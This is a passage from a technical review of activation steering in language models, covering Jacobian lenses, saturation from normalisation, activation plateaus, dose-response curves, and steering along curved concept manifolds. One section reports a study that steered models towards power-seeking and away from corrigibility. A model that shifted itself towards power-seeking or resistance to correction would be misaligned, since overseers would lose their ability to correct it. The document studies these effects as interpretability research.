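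This is direct evidence that a fixed vector can have a small, consistent effect across prompts. The largest requested change was only 0.2 nats, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 1.2. The effect was consistent in averages over eight prompts, so some individual prompts may have moved the wrong way. The reference texts were continuations of the same four prompts that supplied the metric, so this test doesn't show that the update has no effect on unrelated new text.

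### Averaging the Jacobian itself

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages J and not G. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it to find out which words a hidden state inclines a model to produce, at once or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculated the Jacobian from the hidden state at one position to the final hidden state at that position and every later one. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J̄ per layer. The lens then replaces all the later layers with this matrix:

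word probabilities = softmax(W norm(J̄h)),

where the rows of W are the unembedding vectors and "norm" is the model's final rescaling.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to h directly, which amounts to setting J̄ to the identity. This works reasonably well in late layers, where little processing remains, and worse in early ones. The tuned lens instead fits a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. The researchers found that the tuned lens tended to skip to the final answer, while the J-lens showed intermediate results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

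The lens also gives a direction for each word y, v(y) = J̄ᵀu(y). This is q = Jᵀβ with the word's unembedding vector u(y) as the probe β and the average Jacobian J̄ in place of the current prompt's Jacobian J. Adding v(y) to a hidden state is therefore an ordinary step along this version of q, with no correction for cost.

Such directions can still change the output. The researchers asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the hidden state's component along the chosen item's direction with one along another item's direction, for example replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby". The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

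They then repeated the exchange with vectors closer to an ordinary mean difference. Each vector was the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]", minus the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's squared length, but exchanging it succeeded in 59% of trials. Exchanging the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%. For this task, most of a typical concept vector's squared length lay in directions that had almost no effect on the answer. The remainder may well matter for other outputs, since the J-lens selects directions by their effect on words.

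Averaging Jacobians across prompts is meant to remove whatever is specific to one prompt. A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to mention a concept and how it uses the concept in that prompt. Discarding the prompt-specific use makes sense for reading hidden states, but it can seriously hurt steering, because that use determines what the added vector does on that prompt.

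In the one-neuron example, the step (0.1, 0) arrived as (0.1, 0) on one prompt and (0.1, 0.3) on the other. The average Jacobian predicts (0.1, 0.15), which is wrong for both. If the neuron instead raised y on half of the prompts and lowered it by the same amount on the rest, the effects would cancel and the average Jacobian would predict no change in y, even though the step changed y on every prompt.

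Averaging G avoids this cancellation, because the changes in the output that it measures are never negative. With H as the identity, the step changes the output by 0.005 nats on one prompt and 0.05 on the other, or 0.0275 on average. Calculating the change from the average Jacobian gives only 0.016. The average Jacobian also omits which tokens are likely on a given prompt, since that information is in H.

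The lens is also a looser approximation because it multiplies the Jacobian, which describes the effect of small changes, by the whole hidden state. The researchers report that its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers, where the most processing still lies ahead. They also report that their main findings hold up when they vary the number of prompts or hold the attention patterns fixed, so the average seems stable. But a stable average can describe individual prompts badly, so checking a J-lens direction on a particular prompt requires that prompt's own Jacobian or a trial run with the vector added.

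## Why large steps stop behaving like small ones

The formulas in the previous section describe steps that barely change the output. Picozzi's edits, for example, shifted the target's log-odds by at most 0.4. Steering in practice needs much larger effects. When the wedding vector raised the share of completions that mention weddings from about 2% to over 90%, the log-odds of a mention rose by about 6. At this scale, a step's effect is no longer proportional to its size, partly because layers rescale the state they read and partly because the output often hardly responds to disturbances below a threshold.

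### A long step mostly turns the hidden state

The rescaling makes each part of a layer respond to the direction of h and not to its length. If v is at right angles to h, and αv is k times as long as h, then h + αv points at an angle of arctan k from h. The last two columns of the table show what the next layer uses if it rescales this sum to the original length of h.

| Step length relative to h | Angle turned | Component along v | Component along h |
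|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 76° | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 84° | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Doubling a step that is as long as h turns the state only 18 degrees further, and no step can turn it more than 90 degrees. The addition leaves h intact, but the rescaling shrinks it, so a long step weakens everything else the state contained, including information about the prompt.

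Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove what happens as α grows without limit. Every later layer reads a rescaled state, so there is a limit to how much it can add to the residual stream. The steering vector has no such limit and eventually outweighs both h and all the later additions. The model's final rescaling then removes α, and the logits approach

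W norm(v),

where the rows of W are the unembedding vectors. This is the logit lens applied to the steering vector. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so beyond some strength every prompt gets nearly the same next-token distribution.

The words in that distribution can still fit the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed mean differences for 12 concepts and added them at α = 200. The most likely next tokens included "terror" and "murderous" for evil, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics.

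### How far a fixed vector turns each state

Adding the same vector turns a short hidden state further than a long one. For example, a vector of length 10 at right angles to the hidden state turns a state of length 8 by 51 degrees and a state of length 12 by 40 degrees. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much these lengths vary in seven models, at a layer three-quarters of the way through each, in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean length, averaged over ten collections of text.

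| Model | Last token of the prompt | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% |

Gemma's figure for the last prompt token ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this variation to an extra normalisation step that Gemma applies after each part of a layer. Hidden states also grow longer with depth, so the same vector turns the state less at a later layer than at an early one. A value of α that works at one layer of one model is therefore a poor guide to the right value at other layers or in other models.

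### Rotating instead of adding

Rotation-based steering sets the angle directly. Let s be the steering direction scaled to length one, r the length of h, and c the cosine between h and s. Then

h = r(c s + √(1 − c²) n),

where n is the unit direction of the part of h at right angles to s. Spherical steering keeps r and replaces c with a chosen target γ:

h′ = r(γ s + √(1 − γ²) n).

Every token's hidden state then reaches the same alignment with the concept, whatever its original length. Supporters of the method also argue that a hidden state represents a concept by its direction, not its length, so a good edit should not change the length.

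Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments support the claim that a hidden state's direction carries more information about a concept than its length does. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on the original hidden states, the same states scaled to length one, and the lengths alone. Probes trained on the rescaled states worked about as well as those trained on the originals, while probes trained on the lengths did little better than chance.

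Keeping the length fixed was less helpful. Aparin and Gaintseva compared spherical steering with addition, adjusting the strength of the addition for each token so that both methods produced the same direction and differed only in length. At high γ, spherical steering raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, much more than addition did. It also lost more accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

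The formulas suggest a reason. If a state h is at right angles to s, reaching γ = 0.7 by addition requires a vector almost as long as h. The original content keeps its full length, so the state's total length grows to 1.4r, whereas rotation keeps the total at r by shrinking the original content to 0.71r.

Making the rotated state 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at γ = 0.7, while scores on the steered concepts changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The 20% increase was the largest tested, so the best length may be greater. A 40% increase would reproduce ordinary addition for the state just described.

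Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more capacity to hold the context alongside the concept. This can't be the whole explanation, because the next layer rescales the state and so works from the same input at either length. The extra length matters only because it makes later layers' additions relatively smaller. It may therefore protect information already in the residual stream from layers that work poorly on an unusual state.

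The evidence about length is also less consistent than the evidence about direction. Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector with and without scaling the result back to its original length. Perplexity and task scores hardly differed between the two versions, although these also differ only in length. All the comparisons used one layer per model and one random seed.

### Activation plateaus

Normalisation gradually makes the response less linear, but other experiments found sudden jumps. *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports that when hidden states near the start of GPT-2 Small were rotated in random directions, the KL divergence from the original output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This flat region, or activation plateau, appeared only around states that the model had produced. When the rotation started from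 random vectors with the same mean and covariance as those states, the output began to change immediately.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real states. They took prompts that differed only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". At the last position, they replaced the state after the first layer with

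A + α(B − A),

where A and B are the states for the two prompts and α runs from 0 to 1. This amounts to adding a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. They then measured how far the final hidden state had moved.

Qwen2-0.5B's output stayed close to the first prompt's output, changed abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly linear. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy different "stable regions", while similar prompts often share one.

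They also mapped flat slices through three real states, colouring each point red, green or blue according to which state's output it most resembled. In an untrained OLMo-7B, the colours blended smoothly. As training progressed, they separated into solid patches with increasingly sharp borders. Tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts showed the same sharpening with training. Larger models had steeper jumps, except for Gemma, and the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

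Plateaus matter less for vectors added later in the network. When Janiak and colleagues moved the edit from the first layer of Qwen2-1.5B to the seventh, the curves became smoother, but a clear jump remained. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced this to the number of layers between the edit and the measurement. In GPT-2 Large, each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundaries sharper.

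A simple function reproduces this effect. Suppose a layer turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 3x² − 2x³, which pushes it slightly towards the nearer end. Four such layers turn 0.3 into 0.005, 0.4 into 0.10, 0.6 into 0.90 and 0.7 into 0.995. Stacking the layers turns the gentle curve of a single layer into two plateaus with a steep slope between them. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so a Jacobian calculated there predicts that no step will have any effect.

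Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the plateaus come mostly from the feed-forward networks. Holding these networks' outputs constant during the interpolation removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The Jacobians of the feed-forward networks also grew sharply at the boundaries. A version of GPT-2 Large without the usual normalisation produced almost identical curves, which suggests that the plateaus and the saturation described earlier have separate causes.

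Measurements of the added vector also suggest that later layers counteract it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked the difference between the steered and unsteered residual streams after an injection. The two streams became more closely aligned at later layers, which could happen just because hidden states grow in magnitude and the injected vector makes up less of them. But the difference along the injected direction also shrank in absolute terms, so later layers must have written something that partly cancels it.

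### Whether real feature directions get through

One explanation for such cancellation starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Each active feature then causes small false readings of others, which the model has to suppress without losing the real signals. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested one of this theory's predictions, that a disturbance along a single feature should affect the model more than an equally large disturbance spread over two.

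They rotated the hidden state at layer 2 towards a direction d while keeping its length fixed:

h(θ) = cos θ h + sin θ |h| d⊥,

where d⊥ is the unit direction of the part of d at right angles to h. The response was the distance that the state moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. For each pair of directions, they found the angle at which the response reached a threshold, set at half the maximum of the less responsive direction. They repeated this for mixtures of the two directions and fitted the curve

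(x/x₁)ᵖ + (y/y₁)ᵖ = 1.

Here x and y are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the threshold, and x₁ and y₁ are the amounts needed when each acts alone. If p = 2, a mixture is as effective as a pure direction once the units are adjusted. If p is larger, the mixture needs a larger step. As p grows without limit, each direction has to reach its own threshold separately.

The main experiment tested six kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B, three of which were controls. The other three were candidates for real features: mean differences between contrasting prompts, directions from MELBO (a method that searches for directions with large effects on later layers), and directions from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to break hidden states into a few active features).

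| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean differences for concepts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Mean differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variation in the data | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The mean differences between random prompts are the best control, because they are computed by the same subtraction as the concept directions and differ only in lacking a shared concept. Gradually rotating the concept directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0. The result for concept directions also held in five other models, with additions instead of rotations, and with KL divergence as the measure of response.

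These exponents describe a small effect. For two equally sensitive directions, p = 2.42 means an equal mixture has to be about 6% larger than a pure step to cross the threshold. If each direction had a completely separate threshold, the mixture would have to be 41% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is probably bigger, since their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small network with known features, p was 3–3.4 for the exact directions and fell to 2.3–2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to those was about 0.8.

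A value of p even slightly above 2 matters for theory, because a quadratic formula, such as the pullback metric, gives p = 2 for directions that don't interact. Such a formula also has only as many independent directions as the hidden state has coordinates, so it can't single out the much larger number of features that superposition requires.

### Curved space or corrected noise

Plateaus could mean that the model doesn't treat hidden-state space as flat. The same vector would then have almost no effect in the middle of a region and a large effect near its edge, and the region the state entered next would depend on where it started. Alternatively, the model may be correcting noise. In that case, a feature direction would have the same meaning everywhere, and the added vector would only need to be too large for the model to correct.

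The exponents support error correction, because a general resistance to disturbance wouldn't explain why concept directions differ from random differences. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that training may instead have made the model robust in some broader way, or that later layers may push unusual states back towards the curved surface where natural ones lie. In preliminary work, they also searched for directions with a high p and found some that didn't behave like features.

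An earlier experiment is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of error correction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested artificial hidden states made by adding together feature directions from a sparse autoencoder. If a hidden state were just a sum of independent features, these states should have had plateaus like those around real ones. Their plateaus were less flat, even when the features' frequencies and the angles between them matched those in real states. The autoencoder's directions may be inaccurate, but the result suggests the model also responds to which features occur together.

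Both explanations rule out an effect proportional to α, since even a real feature direction has to cross the plateau. They differ on what happens after that. If the model is only correcting noise, a strong enough vector should produce the same concept on nearly every prompt. Testing this requires a separate curve for each prompt, but most studies of steering strength report averages.

### Dose-response curves

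Averaging over prompts can hide sudden jumps in the individual outputs. Suppose the output for each prompt switches abruptly to the target concept, at thresholds spread evenly between α = 2 and α = 6. The proportion of outputs that have switched then rises linearly over that range.

The opposite mistake is to infer a plateau that isn't there, because softmax can turn a steady rise in log-odds into an apparent jump in probability. If a concept's log-odds start at −5 and rise by 1 for each unit of α, its probability is 0.7% at α = 0, 5% at 2, 27% at 4, 73% at 6 and 95% at 8. Janiak and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring distances between final hidden states.

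Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the expected curves for a simplified model in which each context and each token belong to one concept and training is perfect. The model has no normalisation, so every logit changes at a constant rate. In this model, most tokens rise in probability and then fall, like "mother" in the three-word example, and tokens for the target concept peak later than others. The target concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. Cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens of ordinary text, rises with α² for small steps.

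Their tests on eleven real models mostly matched these predictions. At each steering strength, they sampled 32 completions of 12 prompts and asked another model whether the concept was present. The proportion of completions containing the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve. In some cases it fell because punctuation had become the most likely token. Cross-entropy rose on both sides of α = 0 and then levelled off, as predicted for very large α.

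Other studies found that the concept itself weakens at high strengths. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of most personality traits rose at low coefficients, peaked, and then declined as the coefficient increased towards 20. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero. A few traits, mainly related to style or formatting, benefited from stronger steering. These results may differ from the S-shaped curves partly because of how the outputs were scored. A string of joyful words contains the concept of joy, but it doesn't express a joyful personality in answer to a question.

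Results from 2026 also show that loss of fluency limits how large a useful step can be. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven question modes. The output matched the target mode better as α increased, with best scores above 0.9 for four modes but only about 0.6 for one. Fluency and formatting deteriorated at large α. In tests on Qwen3.6-27B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering shifted the hidden states further as the coefficient grew. At high coefficients, cross-entropy rose and a judge found the text less coherent.

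Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength α in two stages. An experimenter first finds the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt, then chooses a lower strength that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping cross-entropy within a fixed limit. Even then, a single value of α is a compromise, because in their model the strength at which each token's probability peaks depends on the prompt.

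## Concepts whose values lie along a curve

Steering at half strength relies on the fourth premise, that the midpoint of a straight line between two values of a concept represents something in between. The best-known counterexample is the days of the week. Engels and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday.

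If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart, and Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is then cos(77°), or 0.22, from the centre, and at the centre no day is favoured. The midpoint between two neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, so a short step stays close to the circle.

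Suppose each day's output score is the dot product of the hidden state with that day's position. Along the arc from Monday to Thursday, the highest-scoring day always scores at least 0.90. At the midpoint of the straight path, Tuesday and Wednesday score highest among the days but reach only 0.20 each, so an unrelated word with a constant score of 0.5 would outscore them. Without such a word, Tuesday and Wednesday still lead in the right order, but for only 29% of the path, compared with 67% of the arc. So on a flat circle, straight steering still produces the intermediate days, but with lower scores and for a smaller share of the path.

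### What a circle rules out

People use "nonlinear" to mean different things, sometimes only that a concept needs more than one dimension. A map of cities needs two coordinates, but if a model stored the map flat, every point on a straight line between two cities would still represent a real place.

A concept's values may also lie on a curve inside a linear subspace. For example, the days of the week form a circle in a plane, and naturally occurring hidden states lie only on that circle. Even a concept with a single coordinate, such as age, can follow a curve that bends through many dimensions.

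The circle of weekdays can still be described linearly. Two linear probes, one for each axis of the plane containing the circle, recover a day's position exactly. A matrix that rotates the plane by 51.4 degrees moves every day to the next, and this rotation is also a linear operation. However, no single steering vector can do the same. If adding v moved every day to the next, adding it seven times would lead back to the start, so 7v would be zero and v would have no effect.

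### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether following such a curve gives better outputs than cutting across it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The four tasks had 49, 84, 48 and 909 prompts, respectively. They made all the edits on the last token of the prompt at layer 28, only about three layers before the output.

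To fit the activation manifold, the researchers reduced the hidden states to their 64 directions of greatest variation and averaged the states that shared a correct answer. They then drew a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through these averages. The result was a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities of all the values, plus one "other" category for the remaining tokens. They took square roots before fitting the curve, because the ordinary distance between square roots is, up to a constant, the Hellinger distance between distributions:

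d(p, q) = (1/√2) × length of (√p − √q).

They compared distances between points on the activation curve with distances along the output curve. They then steered between pairs of answers through 50 points, either along the activation curve or along a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. At each point, they measured the distance from the output to the nearest point on the curve of natural outputs, using −log Σ√(p(y)q(y)). They added up these distances, so a lower total means more natural outputs.

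| Task | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight line | Departure from natural outputs, curve | Departure from natural outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any day of the week.

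The flat circle predicts the unrelated tokens but not the jumps. The jumps could be explained if each day also had its own direction outside the plane of the circle. If each day's position has an extra component of length 0.6 in that direction, Monday and Thursday each score 0.23 at the midpoint of the straight path, while Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.20, so the output switches directly from Monday to Thursday. The correlations also support this explanation. On a flat circle, straight-line and arc distances would correlate at about 0.98, well above the 0.89 that Wurgaft and colleagues measured.

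The high correlations along the curve show only that the order and spacing of the values agree, not that the curves have the same shape. If values are roughly evenly spaced on two curves, the distance along each curve between any two values is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. The correlation will then be close to 1 whenever the order matches.

The naturalness measure also fails to detect skipped days, because it penalises only the time spent in unnatural mixtures. An output that stayed at "Monday" for 25 points and then switched instantly to "Thursday" would have a total of almost zero, because both distributions are natural. The plots of probability along each path are better evidence of whether the output passes through the values in order. For weekdays, the straight path's total of 0.93 over 50 points corresponds to a typical overlap, Σ√(p(y)q(y)), of 0.98 with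 the nearest natural output, compared with 0.99 for the curve. The difference is larger for ages, where the overlap is 0.76 for the straight path and 0.90 for the curve.

Even there, some of the success comes from how the curve was built. It passes exactly through the average state for Tuesday, so the model's preference for Tuesday at that point is unsurprising. The straight path also replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the hidden state, while the curved path replaced only the 64 fitted directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own state. This difference may explain some of the gap in naturalness.

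The method also works in two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the cells of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model random walks of 2,048 nouns across the grid. The hidden states formed a curved sheet. Moving along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged, while moving along the other changed the column and left the row almost unchanged. Steering in a straight line made the prediction jump between cells. The model had learned this grid from the prompt alone, so the result isn't limited to structures familiar from training.

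### Whether the outputs lead back to the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 distributions along the curve of natural outputs and searched for a path of hidden states that would produce them. The search started from the straight line, which makes the path's move towards the activation curve more convincing. The fitted curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the recovered path for weekdays, 75% for months, 78% for letters and 47% for ages, compared with 42%, 32%, 23% and 24% for a straight line.

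This result wasn't guaranteed, because many hidden states can produce the same seven probabilities. But restricting the search to the 32 directions in which natural states varied most favoured agreement, as did excluding movement outside the fitted curve's directions from the comparison. Even so, more than half of the variation in the path for ages remained unexplained.

The output targets also came from the curve of natural outputs, which matters because the shortest path between two outputs can leave that curve. In the Fisher–Rao distance introduced earlier, two distributions with no tokens in common are π apart. Changing "Monday" directly into "Thursday" therefore covers a distance of π, while going through Tuesday and Wednesday covers about 3π. The direct switch should also be shorter under a metric that counts every change in the output, such as the pullback metric, but it would pass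 through mixtures of Monday and Thursday, which the model rarely produces on its own.

Wurgaft and colleagues found support for this reasoning in a small video model, which they trained to predict the next frame as a car drove out of a valley. The car's position followed a curve in the model's 64-coordinate encoding of each frame. Frames decoded from points along this curve showed the car moving smoothly, while those decoded along a straight line showed it blurred. When the target outputs followed the natural curve, the recovered paths were on average 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. When the targets instead took the shortest route between the two output distributions, the recovered path left the activation curve.

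The close agreement in the video model is partly a result of how the output was defined, as a distribution over positions computed from each encoding's distance to points on the activation curve. The shortest-route result is still informative. The activation curve and the output geometry agree roughly when the outputs have to stay natural, but a metric derived from outputs doesn't impose that condition by itself.

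### Moving a mean without widening the spread

When a concept's values lie along a curve, steering in a straight line can also change something the experimenter meant to keep fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the hidden states formed a smooth curve.

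They then added half the mean difference between the last-layer states for 700 and 300 to the states for 300, aiming for a mean of 500 and an unchanged spread. The mean shifted as intended, but the distribution became much wider. Steering along a fitted curve kept the spread closer to 100. They plotted the widening but did not quantify it.

The result seems odd at first, because straight steering should be ideal here. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a number x under a normal distribution with mean m is −(x − m)²/(2 × 100²). The difference between the log-probabilities for means of 700 and 300 is then 400x/100² plus a constant. At the last layer, ignoring the final rescaling, adding half the steering vector adds half this difference to the log-probabilities, which gives a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100.

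The widening must therefore come from the rescaling or from ways in which the model's distributions differ from exact normal curves. Flat tails would be enough to cause it. Suppose each log-probability follows the normal curve until it is 5 nats below the peak and then levels off. Both endpoints have a standard deviation of about 110, but the midpoint has one of about 220. The midpoint is wider because each endpoint's peak lies in the other's flat tail, which doesn't suppress it enough. Sarfati and colleagues don't test this explanation.

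Linear probes distinguished nine different means with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 at the first layer was less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve. Steering with the difference between the probe weights for 700 and 300 also widened the distribution. Updating the probe direction along the way kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

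The model also produces wide distributions without steering when the evidence changes. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the source's mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Straight steering still fails to change the mean alone, because it also changes the model's uncertainty.

Sarfati and colleagues also measured how the average state shifted when only the mean changed and when only the spread changed, then added the two shifts to predict the state when both changed. The predictions missed the true averages. The two properties therefore interact, and adding shifts along two separate curves doesn't give the correct combined state, even if each curve fits well.

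### When the best direction depends on the starting point

If a concept's values lie along a curve, the best steering direction should depend on the starting point. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for this dependence in Llama-3.2-1B, using questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They clustered the hidden states for non-corrigible answers and computed the mean difference between each cluster and the matching corrigible answers. These vectors pointed well away from the overall mean difference.

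A cluster's difference vector can point away from the overall direction even when the data have no curvature. Suppose the class averages are 2 units apart horizontally, and each state scatters around its class average independently of its partner. If a cluster of negative states is centred 1 unit above the negative average, its partners will still be centred on the positive average. The cluster's difference vector is then (2, −1), which is 27 degrees from the overall direction.

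Raval and colleagues also measured the shortest distance between hidden states along a surface learned by autoencoders, and divided it by the straight-line distance between the autoencoders' compressed codes. They interpret ratios far from 1 as evidence against a flat space. However, a flat surface encoded at half its size would give a ratio of 2, and a flat surface stretched unevenly by the encoding would give a range of ratios. The ratio, as the paper defines it, therefore depends on the choice of scale as well as on curvature.

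Their steering method first uses polynomial kernel PCA to turn a hidden state into a small set of features built from products of its coordinates. It then takes a fixed step in this feature space along the difference between the class means, maps the result back to a hidden state, and adds back the part of the original that the features didn't capture. A straight step in feature space becomes a curved one in hidden-state space, with a length and direction that depend on the starting point.

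On artificial data with two classes on patches of a sphere, this method performed about as well as linear steering at low curvature and better at high curvature. But increasing the curvature also shrank the sphere, so a step of the same length covered more of it. The comparison doesn't show how much of linear steering's worse performance at high curvature came from overshooting.

Raval and colleagues then compared the methods on eight traits in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. Curveball steering did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, linear steering did better in five, and one was a tie. These results are mixed, although the researchers describe the gains as consistent. The table shows some of the largest differences and the corrigibility result for Llama.

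| Trait and model | Linear steering | Curveball steering |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, Llama | +16 points | +47 points |
| Corrigibility, Phi | +2.1 points | +93.4 points |
| Rudeness, Llama | +85.7 | +26.1 |
| Corrigibility, Llama | +21 points | +17 points |

A judge model scored rudeness from 0 to 100, and the other rows give the change in the probability of choosing the target answer. Linear steering did better on corrigibility in Llama, even though Raval and colleagues used that case to show that different regions need different directions. In Phi, linear steering moved none of the four multiple-choice traits by more than 2.9 points. This could reflect curved concepts or a poorly chosen strength or layer, and comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would help tell which.

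Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain uneven steering with a straight direction for each concept rather than a curve. They let these directions overlap, as in superposition, so steering towards one concept also affects others.

For a particular prompt, let v_d be the difference between a hidden state that would express the concept and the prompt's current hidden state. Any steering vector has one part along v_d and another perpendicular to it. Gao and colleagues treat v_d as the axis of a cylinder and summarise the perpendicular part in a plane across that axis, where some directions help the concept appear and others hinder it. The cylinder is a coordinate system around one prompt, not a surface on which hidden states lie, so it doesn't contradict the circular arrangement of weekdays.

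The experiments covered 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, at two layers in each model. Shrinking the part of the steering vector perpendicular to v_d kept the text coherent up to higher strengths but delayed the concept's appearance. Removing that part completely gave the most stable outputs. A straight step can therefore work well when it is computed for each prompt.

Gao and colleagues also argue that you can't tell from v_d which directions in the plane will help. As evidence, they report that prompts with similar v_d didn't need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034). Their theory predicts a correlation near zero, but a noisy judge or a coarse measure of the required strength would also produce one. Overlapping concepts, ordinary scatter and curvature can all make a single vector work unevenly, so uneven steering isn't by itself evidence of a curve.

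### Learning a path from the outputs

A fitted curve requires labelled answers and a decision about whether they form a loop or a line. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, replaced both with a list of relevant tokens, such as the seven day names. They trained an encoder φ so that the distance between φ(h) for two prompts matched the Hellinger distance between the model's output probabilities for those tokens. The encoder's Jacobian J then defines a metric on hidden states,

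JᵀJ + εI,

where ε is a small constant that gives every direction some length. This is a cheaper stand-in for the pullback metric, which requires derivatives of the language model itself. To steer, they adjusted the points between two average states until the path was as short as possible under the learned metric.

They repeated the four addition tasks on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, again at layer 28. On the naturalness measure, the learned paths beat the straight and fitted paths by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but did worse than them for letters and ages. The target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable at the end of the learned path as at the end of the better of the other two.

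The shape of the path can't explain the higher probability at the end, since all the methods had the same average state as their target. The learned method replaced all 4,096 coordinates, while the straight and fitted paths replaced only 64 directions, and Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the advantage. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment, only the straight path replaced every coordinate, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the path's shape.

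The good score for weekdays also does not show that the path visits the days in order, because an abrupt switch would score well too. It is unclear how closely the learned metric matches the exact one, because Oozeer and colleagues write in one place that they did not implement the exact metric, and in another that they computed it for weekdays and that the learned metric reproduced it.

### When a straight path is enough

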